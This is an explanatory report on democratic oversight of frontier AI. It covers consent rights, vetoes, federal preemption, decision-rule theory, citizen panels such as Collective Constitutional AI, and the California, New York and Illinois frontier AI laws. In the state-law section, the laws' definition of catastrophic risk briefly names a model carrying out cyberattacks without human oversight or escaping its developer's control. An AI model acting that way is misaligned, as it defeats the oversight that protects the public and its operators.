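# Democratic oversight of frontier AI: who may consent, veto and override across levels of government

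## Consent, veto and override: how governments share a decision

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes any system with capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge". Several US laws and bills instead set a threshold of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such systems, and people across most of the world use the same few models. No single government is accountable to all of those people. Cities, states, national governments and international bodies each have some power to permit or refuse, and their powers overlap. Research on democratic oversight of frontier AI examines how elected bodies and citizens can use that power, and whose decision counts when they disagree.

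Governments oversee at least four separate decisions about frontier AI. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains frontier systems, decides when to start a training run and what safety work to do around it. It is bound by rules from national legislatures, the European Union and, in the United States, mostly the states. The developer also decides on release, which can mean selling access to a model that stays on its own servers or publishing the model's files for anyone to download. A deployer, such as a police force or benefits office, decides whether to use a system, and answers to its own city, state or national government through budgets and purchasing rules. The fourth decision is whether to build a data centre, which needs land, water and a great deal of electricity. A local planning authority normally decides whether it can be built, while utilities and state regulators control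 the power supply.

A government's decisions about frontier AI often affect people outside its territory. A county board that approves a data centre is accountable to the neighbours who will hear the fans, but not to people elsewhere who will use the models trained there. When a state permits a model's release, the effects reach people in every other state, who cannot vote in its elections.

### Consent rights, vetoes and overrides

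A consent right is a rule that an action may not go ahead until a named body agrees. A veto is a power to block an action that would otherwise go ahead. Either one lets the body stop an action, but the results differ when the body does nothing. If a city council holds a consent right over face-recognition software and never schedules the vote, the police cannot use the software. If the council holds only a veto, the police can start using it as soon as the deadline for a veto passes.

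An override is one body's power to set aside another's veto or refusal. In the US, two-thirds of each house of Congress can override the president's veto of a bill. The overriding body may also sit at a different level of government, as when a national minister reverses a local planning refusal. A veto that another body can easily override lets its holder delay a decision and get a public hearing, which may be worth having, but the overriding body makes the final decision.

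One way to decide which level of government should hold these powers is subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs to the lowest level able to take it effectively. The European Union has written a version of it into its treaties. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described the trade-off behind it in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), a study of German and European institutions. Larger units have the resources and reach to solve problems that smaller ones cannot, but people in smaller units have more similar preferences, so a collective choice comes closer to what each of them wants. For AI, applying the principle depends mostly on what each level can decide effectively. A city can decide whether its own police use a system, but it has no effective say over whether a downloadable model exists.

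### Preemption, and what Washington may not do

American law handles clashes between levels of government through the long-established doctrine of preemption, under which a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. Courts derive the doctrine from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, sorts preemption cases by how Congress shows its intent to displace state law.

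In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that federal law displaces state law, and the exact wording determines how much is displaced. A clause barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones prevents states from requiring more than federal law does. In implied preemption, courts infer from a statute's structure and purpose that it displaces state law. They find field preemption where federal rules are so pervasive that they leave no room for state additions, or where the federal interest dominates, as in nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals. They find conflict preemption where a company cannot obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs a federal goal.

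The "cannot obey both" test is broader than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has found compliance with both laws impossible even where a company could have asked the federal government for permission to comply with the state law, or could have stopped selling the product. Federal law can also override state law that an express preemption clause does not cover. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court held that federal car-safety rules displaced state lawsuits that fell outside the statute's preemption clause.

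Preemption also varies in whether it sets a ceiling or a floor. Ceiling preemption bars lower governments from requiring more than the higher law does. Floor preemption displaces weaker lower-level laws but leaves stronger ones in place. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since a state may set a higher one. Congress often protects state law through a savings clause, which preserves named categories of it. Duke University (2022) cautions in a guide to preemption that the legal effect of a savings clause depends greatly on its specific words. One clause might preserve stricter state standards, while another might preserve only an injured person's right to sue. A bill's sponsors can therefore call it a floor even if its text leaves states with very little power. Members of Congress are now fighting over whether federal AI law should set a floor or a ceiling.

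Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic "police power", their general authority over health, safety and welfare. This presumption gives state laws only weak protection. The Supreme Court has invoked it inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision several federal appeals courts have refused to apply it to clauses that expressly preempt state law. The Court has also declined to apply it in fields with a long federal presence, such as shipping. Lawyers could plausibly argue either way about whether a state AI safety law falls in such a field.

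Congress can preempt state law, but it cannot command state legislatures or officials. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs carry out federal background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a federal statute that forbade states to authorise sports betting, because Congress cannot order a legislature to pass a law or to refrain from passing one. A valid preemption provision must regulate private parties. Congress can therefore give AI developers a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, but it cannot simply instruct state legislatures not to regulate AI.

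Congress can, however, offer states money with conditions attached. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid funding, more than a tenth of an average state's budget. There is a wide gap between those two cases, and a state that depends on a grant may have no practical way to refuse its conditions. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) propose that courts treat such conditions as constitutional contracts that local jurisdictions may lawfully decline.

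Cities have weaker legal protection than states. A state creates its cities and can expand, reduce or withdraw their powers, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907). Some state constitutions grant cities "home rule", a general power over local affairs; elsewhere a city has only the powers the state has given it. The rule that stops the federal government from commanding state officials also protects cities, but it does not limit what a state legislature can do to them. A state can therefore usually override a city's veto over an AI system or a data centre.

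### The arithmetic of agreement

If *n* governments decide independently whether to agree, and each agrees with probability *p*, the chance that they all agree is *p^n*. When *p* is 0.95, five governments all agree 77% of the time, and fifty all agree 8% of the time.

If the rule is relaxed so that only 40 of the 50 governments must agree, the proposal passes more than 99.9% of the time. On average only two or three governments refuse, and it takes eleven refusals to block the proposal.

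In the reverse case, one government's permission is enough to release a model everywhere. If each of *n* governments independently refuses with probability 0.95, the chance that at least one permits the release is 1 − 0.95^*n*, or 92% for fifty governments.

| Number of governments | All agree, if each agrees with probability 0.95 | At least one permits, if each refuses with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
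| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 27 (the EU's member states) | 25% | 75% |
| 50 | 8% | 92% |

The two columns add up to 100% because they describe the same event with the labels swapped. In both, a single government that departs from the others decides the outcome. The right-hand column fits published model files best, since anyone can copy them across a border. It fits a model on a company's servers less well, because the company can switch off access country by country if a government demands it.

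These figures treat governments' decisions as independent, but governments read the same test results, hear the same lobbyists and follow their parties. If the fifty governments fall into two blocs of 25 that each vote as one, the chance of unanimity rises from 8% to 90%, and the chance of a stray permission drops from 92% to about 10%. Correlation can also make approval less likely. Under the 40-out-of-50 rule, a bloc of eleven can block approval by refusing together, and if it does so one time in twenty, the pass rate falls to about 95%.

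A single value of *p* does not capture the differences between governments. If one government is certain to refuse, the chance of unanimity is zero, however willing the others are. The value of *p* is also not fixed in advance, because a government that knows its signature is indispensable has a reason to withhold it until it gets something in return.

### What a demanding rule costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built that last point into a general theory of decision rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked what rule a rational person would choose before knowing which side of future votes he would be on. Such a person faces external costs, which other people's actions impose on him, and decision-making costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement.

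In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, external costs and decision-making costs both depend on how many members of a group of *N* must agree. External costs are highest when any one member can act for everybody. They fall as the required number rises and reach zero at unanimity, since nobody consents to his own injury. Decision-making costs rise with the required number. While members are replaceable, the others can leave out anyone who asks too much and turn to somebody else. Near unanimity nobody is replaceable, so each member can gain by holding out. The best rule requires agreement from *K* of the *N* members, where *K* minimizes the sum of the two costs.

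That number varies with the subject. Buchanan and Tullock expect a person to insist on near-unanimity when a decision could do him severe damage. For example, a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a plot may need near-consensus among the owners nearby. Data centres raise the same problem on a larger scale. A single decision-maker requires the least bargaining, as they concede in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, but is dangerous for anybody who might disagree with him.

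When every government must approve a release, each can protect its people by refusing. But when restrictions need unanimous approval, one refusal leaves the developer free to act and the other governments exposed. Buchanan and Tullock's conclusion that unanimity reduces the expected harm from others' actions to zero holds only when the rule covers private actions as well as public ones. Most international bodies require agreement for restrictions, which protects the developer.

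Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, gives a way to predict how hard it will be to change policy in a political system. A veto player is an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required for a change of policy. Policy can therefore change only to an outcome that every veto player prefers to the present situation. The set of such outcomes shrinks as the players become more numerous, as their views move apart, and as each becomes more united internally. A fiftieth government adds no difficulty if its preferences match those of one of the other forty-nine, so the *p^n* formula is wrong to count every added government as a further obstacle. By the same reasoning, Tsebelis groups Italy with the United States as countries with many veto players, and Britain with Greece as countries with one, although textbooks classify them differently.

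Tsebelis makes two further points that bear on AI. Whoever drafts a take-it-or-leave-it proposal can choose the outcome they like best among those the others would accept. And when legislators cannot agree on changes to the law, judges and officials gain room to act on their own. Tsebelis does not treat deadlock as a fault, because people who like the present law have good reason to want a system that makes it hard to change.

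Scharpf was more critical of the systems he studied. His "joint-decision trap" arises when the central government's decisions depend directly on the agreement of the member governments, and that agreement must be unanimous or nearly so. West Germany came close to this because its state governments sat in the upper house of the federal parliament and most important laws needed their approval. The United States does not, since voters elect both houses of Congress and the federal government has its own officials to carry out its laws. Giving American states a right of consent over federal AI decisions would introduce the German model and its problems.

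The trap arises from what Scharpf, following the political economist Elinor Ostrom, calls the default condition, which is what happens if the members fail to agree. Before the first agreement, failure leaves everyone free to act alone. Once a common policy exists and members can no longer leave, failure keeps the old policy in force, so one member who is satisfied with it can preserve it after circumstances have changed. Scharpf's main example is the European Community's farm policy. France wanted access to the German market and Germany wanted high prices, so the governments agreed on both. The high prices led farmers to produce surpluses, and by 1984 the policy cost 16.5 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account), about 65% of Community spending. An international AI agreement with a fixed computing threshold could likewise keep an outdated figure if every member had to approve a new one.

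He saw a worse possibility, in which nobody could act at any level. To create a common market, the centre may have to bar its members from acting separately even on matters where it has no policy of its own, and the members may then fail to agree. Ceiling preemption without a federal standard would put American states in that position.

In his account, members can escape when they treat the matter as a common problem and stop bargaining over individual gains, but he found that bargaining had prevailed in both Germany and Europe. Continued growth and a shared sense of vulnerability help. A serious AI accident might create that sense of vulnerability, but it would be a poor basis for planning.

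### When one permission is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the opposite danger. In its example, *N* actors can each launch the same initiative alone, and all of them want only the common good. Each estimates the initiative's value with some random error. If the initiative is in fact harmful and each actor has probability *p* of mistaking it for beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to lie further above the true value as the group grows.

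They treat the lone veto as the same problem in reverse, because when anyone can block an initiative, the most pessimistic estimate decides. Their model can be used to compare decision rules directly. If five governments assess a release whose true value is either −1 or +1, and their errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, each government gets the sign wrong about 16% of the time. The results under each rule are as follows.

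| Rule | A harmful release goes ahead | A beneficial release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One permission is enough | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting does well because it follows the middle estimate and ignores the extremes. Bostrom and colleagues recommend it as one of several remedies. Actors can also pool their evidence before deciding, or each can set itself a higher threshold for acting, since an actor that turns out to be the only one in favour has probably made a mistake. They point out that deferring to national law does not solve a problem that crosses borders, because the nation with the most favourable view then decides for everyone.

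The model assumes that all governments seek the common good. Scholars of veto players assume the opposite, that an actor with a veto will use it to further her own interests (Ganghof 2003, *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*). A government that collects the tax revenue from a developer while other countries bear much of the risk could consent even if it judged the risk correctly. The model's majority rule also depends on governments' errors being at least partly independent. If five governments rely on the same flawed safety test, a majority vote among them won't correct the test's errors.

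Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a problem with who gets to vote. A vote limited to those able to act excludes the millions of people the action would affect, as well as those who could have developed the means to act but chose not to. For frontier AI, such a vote would exclude most of the world's governments. A country that votes but intends to go ahead whatever the result poses the reverse problem, because it would influence the others' choices without limiting its own.

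The strongest objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. The three philosophers concede that their principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, emphasises that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so biased towards obedience that some recklessness did them good. Neither side has counted the cases. The curse is milder, however, when someone can undo the action. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall files that strangers have already copied, so the case for requiring more than one permission is stronger when a developer plans to release a model's files.

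### Five questions

Narayanan and colleagues compared five American proposals for governing frontier AI by asking why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They left out *when*, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of events. For shared decisions, timing and default matter too much to omit. Five questions bring out how any such arrangement works, whether it is a state statute, a zoning vote or a treaty:

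1. Who holds the power? A council, an agency, a court and a public vote answer to different people.
2. What triggers it? A power that begins only after release comes too late for files that anyone can copy.
3. What happens if nobody decides in time? The answer separates a consent right from a veto, and shows who gains from delay.
4. Who can override the decision, and by what procedure?
5. What can the public read afterwards? Without a published decision and its reasons, voters cannot hold anyone to account, and other governments cannot learn from the evidence.

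## A proposal for community vetoes, and trials of citizen panels

Vetoes and consent rights usually belong to governments, but some researchers want to give them directly to citizens and community groups. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose such a scheme for language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They argue that governments treat AI as a technical matter, rely on experts and consult everyone else mostly for show. They would instead share decisions among seven groups: technical practitioners, academic researchers, elected representatives, civil society organisations, industry, affected communities and international partners. In their view, each group has knowledge that the others cannot supply, and affected communities, for instance, know about harms that an audit would miss.

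The groups' power grows with the risk. For low-risk uses, officials hold hearings and invite public comments. For medium-risk uses, officials convene citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, the groups take part in binding decisions (called co-governance) and hold veto rights.

The scheme has four phases, and the first three last two years each. Cities first test oversight on political chatbots and content-moderation models. From the third year, assessment becomes compulsory for automated political advertising, synthetic news and chatbots aimed at voters. Committees drawn from the different groups can then order design changes, restrictions or a shutdown. From the fifth year, local oversight boards of affected people and technical experts take charge of systems with local effects, such as tools that generate teaching material. The fourth phase is open-ended, with regular revisions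 and experiments in new forms of oversight.

The local boards apply the principle of subsidiarity, but they would have little influence over frontier AI. A board could judge a school's teaching tool, but Sahoo and Chhawacharia give it no say over the release of the underlying model, which serves users everywhere.

### The severity score

Committees would measure risk with an Incident Severity Score between 0 and 1. In its simplest form the score combines four ratings, each also between 0 and 1. Impact (*I*) is the size of the harm to democracy, exploitability (*E*) is how easily someone could misuse the system, replicability (*R*) is how widely others could repeat the harm, and exposure (*X*) is how much of the population the system reaches. Each rating gets a weight, and the four weights add up to 1. There are two formulas:

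Linear score = *w_I* × *I* + *w_E* × *E* + *w_R* × *R* + *w_X* × *X*

Multiplicative score = 1 − (1 − *I*)^*w_I* × (1 − *E*)^*w_E* × (1 − *R*)^*w_R* × (1 − *X*)^*w_X*

Sahoo and Chhawacharia recommend the linear formula when the four factors contribute independently, and the multiplicative one when they make each other worse. For example, a system might have an impact of 0.9, an exploitability of 0.4, a replicability of 0.5 and an exposure of 0.7.

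| Weights for *I*, *E*, *R*, *X* | Linear score | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

If the score is above 0.6, a committee may demand an impact assessment, design changes or regular audits. If it is above 0.8, the committee may suspend deployment. All four scores are above 0.6, but only the last is above 0.8. Because the ratings are the same in all four cases, whether the committee can suspend the system depends on the weights and the formula. A group would get a score of 0.4 if it put all its weight on exploitability, and 0.9 if it put it all on impact.

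The choice of formula matters most for widely used models. The multiplicative score is never lower than the linear one, and it equals 1 whenever any rating with a positive weight equals 1. A model that reached the entire population would therefore get the maximum score even if its impact were zero.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia accept that a single number of this kind is political, but reply that ordinary risk assessments contain political choices too, and that explicit weights at least let people contest those choices. They also want high scores to trigger deliberation rather than an automatic penalty. This is a good defence of the weights, but a less convincing one of the formula, because they don't say who decides whether the factors are independent.

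A more elaborate version of the score uses seven categories of risk to democracy, such as surveillance and electoral manipulation, and uses past incidents to estimate how they interact. Each of the seven groups proposes weights, and a further formula gives more influence to groups with more expertise or more at stake. With the suggested values, affected communities could have about three times the influence of the group with the least. However, the equation for the severity score contains only coefficients fitted to past incidents. Sahoo and Chhawacharia give no equation for including the groups' weights in the score.

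### What the veto amounts to

Sahoo and Chhawacharia promise affected communities veto rights in the main text and describe how these work in an appendix. Communities may petition for an independent review. The committee must then reconsider, and the deployer has to show that it has reduced the risk. Putting the burden of proof on the deployer helps the petitioners, but the committee still decides. The communities therefore have a right to a second hearing, not a right to veto or consent. Sahoo and Chhawacharia do not say whether deployment stops in the meantime, or what happens if the committee never decides.

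Their rule for deadlocks is more powerful than their veto. Groups whose assessments differ widely must explain why and examine how other weightings would change the score. If they still cannot agree, the most protective assessment from directly affected communities prevails. A community that refuses to compromise would then get its way, so it matters greatly who counts as its representative. Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that they have no clear method for identifying legitimate representatives.

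Other parts of the design are inconsistent. The score has three thresholds, which change gradually over the six years. The threshold for extra monitoring rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the one for regulatory review rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the one for an emergency response falls from 0.8 to 0.75. According to the text, the thresholds fall as the system matures, making them more sensitive, but two of the three rise. The cutoff for suspending a system also stays at 0.8 after the emergency threshold drops to 0.75.

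A more serious flaw is that the trigger cannot identify a dangerous system. As written, an emergency response begins in the mature system when at least 5% of past incidents scored above the threshold. That percentage describes the historical record, so it is the same for every system under review.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia list "sovereignty zones" among their contributions in the introduction. This would be their most relevant idea for disputes between levels of government, but they never define the term or use it again. The closest they come is in a list of open problems, where they ask what should limit local decisions that have global effects. The scheme also includes international partners at first, but the list of groups that set the weights has regulatory bodies in their place.

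Nobody has tested the scheme in practice. Sahoo and Chhawacharia plan to score past cases, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal over electoral manipulation, to see whether their thresholds would have prompted action. They consider every case on their list a failure, so the exercise could show whether the thresholds miss real problems, but not whether they would prompt action when none is needed.

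### A veto over military uses of research

Sahoo took the idea further with other co-authors in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which proposes vetoes that would stop institutions from passing AI research on for military or abusive uses. The paper covers universities, funders and research repositories, not levels of government. It argues more generally that ethics reviews produce plenty of knowledge about risks but give nobody the authority to act on it.

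The proposal illustrates this with a toy model. Responsibility is divided equally among a chain of *n* actors, and each additional actor coordinates with probability 0.95. The enforceable share of responsibility is 0.95^(*n* − 1)/*n*. For six actors, the share is about 0.13, compared with 1 under a binding veto.

However, the 1 is an assumption, so the model is not evidence that a veto works. Most of the fall to 0.13 also comes from dividing by six, since even perfect coordination would give only 0.17. In a second part of the model, institutions compete with each other. With the default values and no veto, each chooses a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with a veto, restraint is whatever level the modeller enters. The model also leaves out the cost of blocking harmless research, which a single overly pessimistic actor with a veto could do.

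The historical comparisons are more informative. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. After the study became public in 1972, federal rules required institutions with federal research funding to set up review boards for studies on human subjects. Researchers cannot start such a study until the board approves it, so the board holds a consent right. But the boards have no authority over how others use the published findings, which is what Sahoo and colleagues want to control.

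Their sample charter sets up a university committee of eight: three faculty researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. The committee has 30 days to deliberate, and a veto needs five votes. It publishes its decisions, and researchers can appeal to a separate board. Sahoo and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that affected communities should hold the veto themselves, but under the charter the two community representatives would need three more votes to block a project. The charter has no rule for a committee that misses its deadline. The project would presumably go ahead, since stopping it takes five votes. This proposal, too, is untested, and Sahoo and colleagues call for studies of real veto decisions.

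### Collective Constitutional AI

Citizen panels have a longer practical record than community vetoes. In an early trial at a frontier developer in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns from a written list of principles called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared a constitution from the public with the one Anthropic was using.

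The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. They left out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and each person had to cast at least 30 votes before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

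The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that this kind of training could not fulfil, such as keeping up with current events. They then ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus". Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and a statement's score was the proportion who agreed in one group multiplied by the proportion who agreed in the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's, which had 95. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training.

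The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a chatbot should do, while Anthropic's focused on what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on a broad test of knowledge and language, and the other answered 72.4%. On school mathematics, the scores were 85.6% and 85.2%. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were.

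These results suggest that public input need not make a model worse. They are weaker evidence that the model follows the principles the public chose, because the researchers had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle.

The exercise did not bind Anthropic, which had set no criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting the public's principles. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company later used one of the clauses to train a model that it released.

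### Panels since 2024

More recent panels have mostly advised governments and the wider public. In Ireland, an organisation of patients, scientists and industry convened a jury of 24 people from September to December 2024 to discuss AI in healthcare. The jury called for strong legislation (*Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, The Irish Times, 2025), but only the Irish parliament and government could act on its call.

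The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains 20 proposals by 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland, who met in November 2025. It also includes a survey of 734 residents. The organisers wanted to inform public debate, and the university centre has no power to turn the proposals into law.

A European panel advised a more powerful body. About 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 EU member states spent three months discussing democratic resilience, including AI, and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Commission said these would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, which leaves it free to reject all of them.

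Some official and academic bodies have recommended further assemblies. An Irish parliamentary committee on AI called for one in its first interim report, among 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News's *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the call in its second report in June 2026, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from Fine Gael, a governing party. A report that followed a one-day meeting of 99 participants in Edinburgh in spring 2026 also favours a citizens' assembly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

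Citizens have had stronger powers in other fields. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, defines co-governance by three features: citizens share decision-making authority, have some control over the agenda, and meet regularly over months or years. The definition excludes one-off citizens' juries. In one of the chapter's examples, residents of Porto Alegre, Brazil, decided how to spend more than a tenth of the city's annual budget. More than 14,000 of the city's 1.3 million people took part each year, and the local legislature approved their choices. Citizens had a much weaker role in the chapter's AI examples. In one, a US agency asked for public comments on AI and received 332.

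### How much power a panel has

Ovadya and colleagues devised the Democracy Levels, a scale that measures how much power an organisation has handed over. They use "unilateral authority" to mean a company, government or other body that could otherwise decide alone.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The authority |
| 1 | Gives advice when the authority asks for it | The authority |
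| 2 | Produces a decision that is ready to implement | The authority, but it can amend or veto only by a method fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The process, if its decision is feasible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a set condition occurs | The process, if its decision is feasible |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | A system of democratic checks and balances |

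Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at level 1, along with Meta's Community Forums, in which representative groups discuss AI. Two of the paper's co-authors work at Meta. The Oversight Board that Meta created for content moderation reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts. Its opinions on general policy are only advice, and Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

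At level 1, a company can ignore a panel by doing nothing, whereas at level 2 the panel's decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it by the agreed method. Anthropic could have reached level 2 in 2023 if it had set out beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles. The Irish, Swiss and European panels also fit level 1.

A higher level can be worse if the participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, because a binding process then commits the authority to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore propose a checklist covering the quality of the process, the authority's ability to bind itself and the public's trust in the result. The ability to bind matters most at level 3 and above, because a company can break a promise to obey a panel unless a law or contract prevents it.

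### The People's AI Constitution Council

Government purchasing could supply such a contract. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans serving two-year terms. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions for AI models. Candidate constitutions could come from frontier developers, research organisations, or members of the public who collect 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, would analyse the submissions but not choose among them.

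The Council would bind the government as a buyer, so a developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three constitutions. Other developers could ignore the constitutions. Frazier expects few companies to turn down the contracts, and thinks other large customers would start to prefer models that meet the same standard. He doesn't estimate how much a developer would lose by refusing.

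His case rests partly on the weakness of the alternatives. Many Americans distrust Congress, and a large share would reject whatever values it chose for AI models. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) also reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider AI regulation urgent, while trust in the federal government and technology executives has fallen sharply. Company-run schemes have disappointed too. Facebook let users vote on some of its policies but abandoned the votes after low turnout.

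Frazier's proposal does not say which constitutions would apply if the first Council could not agree on three. A later Congress could repeal the purchasing rule. Officials would also need a way to check that a model follows its constitution, which Huang and colleagues lacked. Frazier considers constitutions very effective at shaping behaviour and cites the progress of Anthropic's recent models, but a condition in a federal contract would need a test that an outsider could repeat.

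### Objections: expertise, speed and selection

People often doubt that ordinary members of such bodies can judge technical questions. Frazier would address this by training participants and having them select constitutions rather than draft them. That seems reasonable for questions of value, such as how a chatbot should handle political arguments, but it is less reassuring for technical ones, such as whether a model's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker.

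Training also gives the trainers influence. Under Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the teaching material, and developers could submit constitutions. As Tsebelis observed of legislatures, whoever drafts the options can steer the outcome. Allowing public submissions reduces this problem, but an organised campaign can collect the required 100,000 signatures much more easily than a group of neighbours can.

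The Irish jury took about four months and the European panel three, and critics fear that such delays would hold back innovation and leave democracies behind their rivals. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better methods, and that companies can act faster than governments can regulate. Sahoo and colleagues make a similar point about their veto, which would add 30 to 60 days to research projects that last for years. Comparing the delay with the length of a project suits university research better than commercial releases.

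A panel can avoid much of the delay by setting general rules in advance and leaving others to apply them to each model. Frazier's Council would work this way. Its constitutions would last two years, and CAISI could call the Council back sooner if AI capabilities outgrew them.

The hardest objections concern who gets chosen. Small panels easily miss minorities. If organisers drew names purely at random, a group making up 5% of the population would have a 29% chance of having no member on a panel of 24, 13% on a panel of 40, and less than 1% on a panel of 100. Organisers can reserve places for particular groups, but only those defined by characteristics they have thought to record. In the Anthropic trial, the survey company's tools did not let the researchers balance the sample by race.

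Even a well-chosen panel can outvote its minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on law and AI training, makes this objection to Collective Constitutional AI, which it describes as a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly addresses the problem. If 99% of one group but only 50% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.495 and fails, even if a large majority of all participants support it. But the software found only two groups, so a small minority spread across both could still be outvoted.

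Finally, the Anthropic trial and the Irish, Swiss and European panels each drew their members from a single country or from the EU, but people across most of the world use the same frontier models. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier developers and national governments. This would address the gap in representation, but because the assembly would be independent of every government, it could not enforce its decisions unless governments or developers agreed to follow them.

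## What California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers

State legislatures, unlike citizens' assemblies, can enforce their decisions on companies, and three have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. The California Legislature passed the first, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators rewrote in early 2026 through the New York State Senate's S 8828. The Illinois General Assembly passed the third, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

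The three laws cover almost the same companies. All three use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, including any later fine-tuning, and place most duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

All three laws concern catastrophic risk. They define it in nearly identical words as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased hiring decisions,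 regardless of how many people they affect.

### What the public can read, and what only the state sees

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The framework covers ten topics, including the security of unreleased model files and the capabilities that would make a model dangerous. The developer sets those danger thresholds itself, but it must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. New York's requirements are slightly stricter than the others because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

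Any frontier developer that releases a new model must also publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can.

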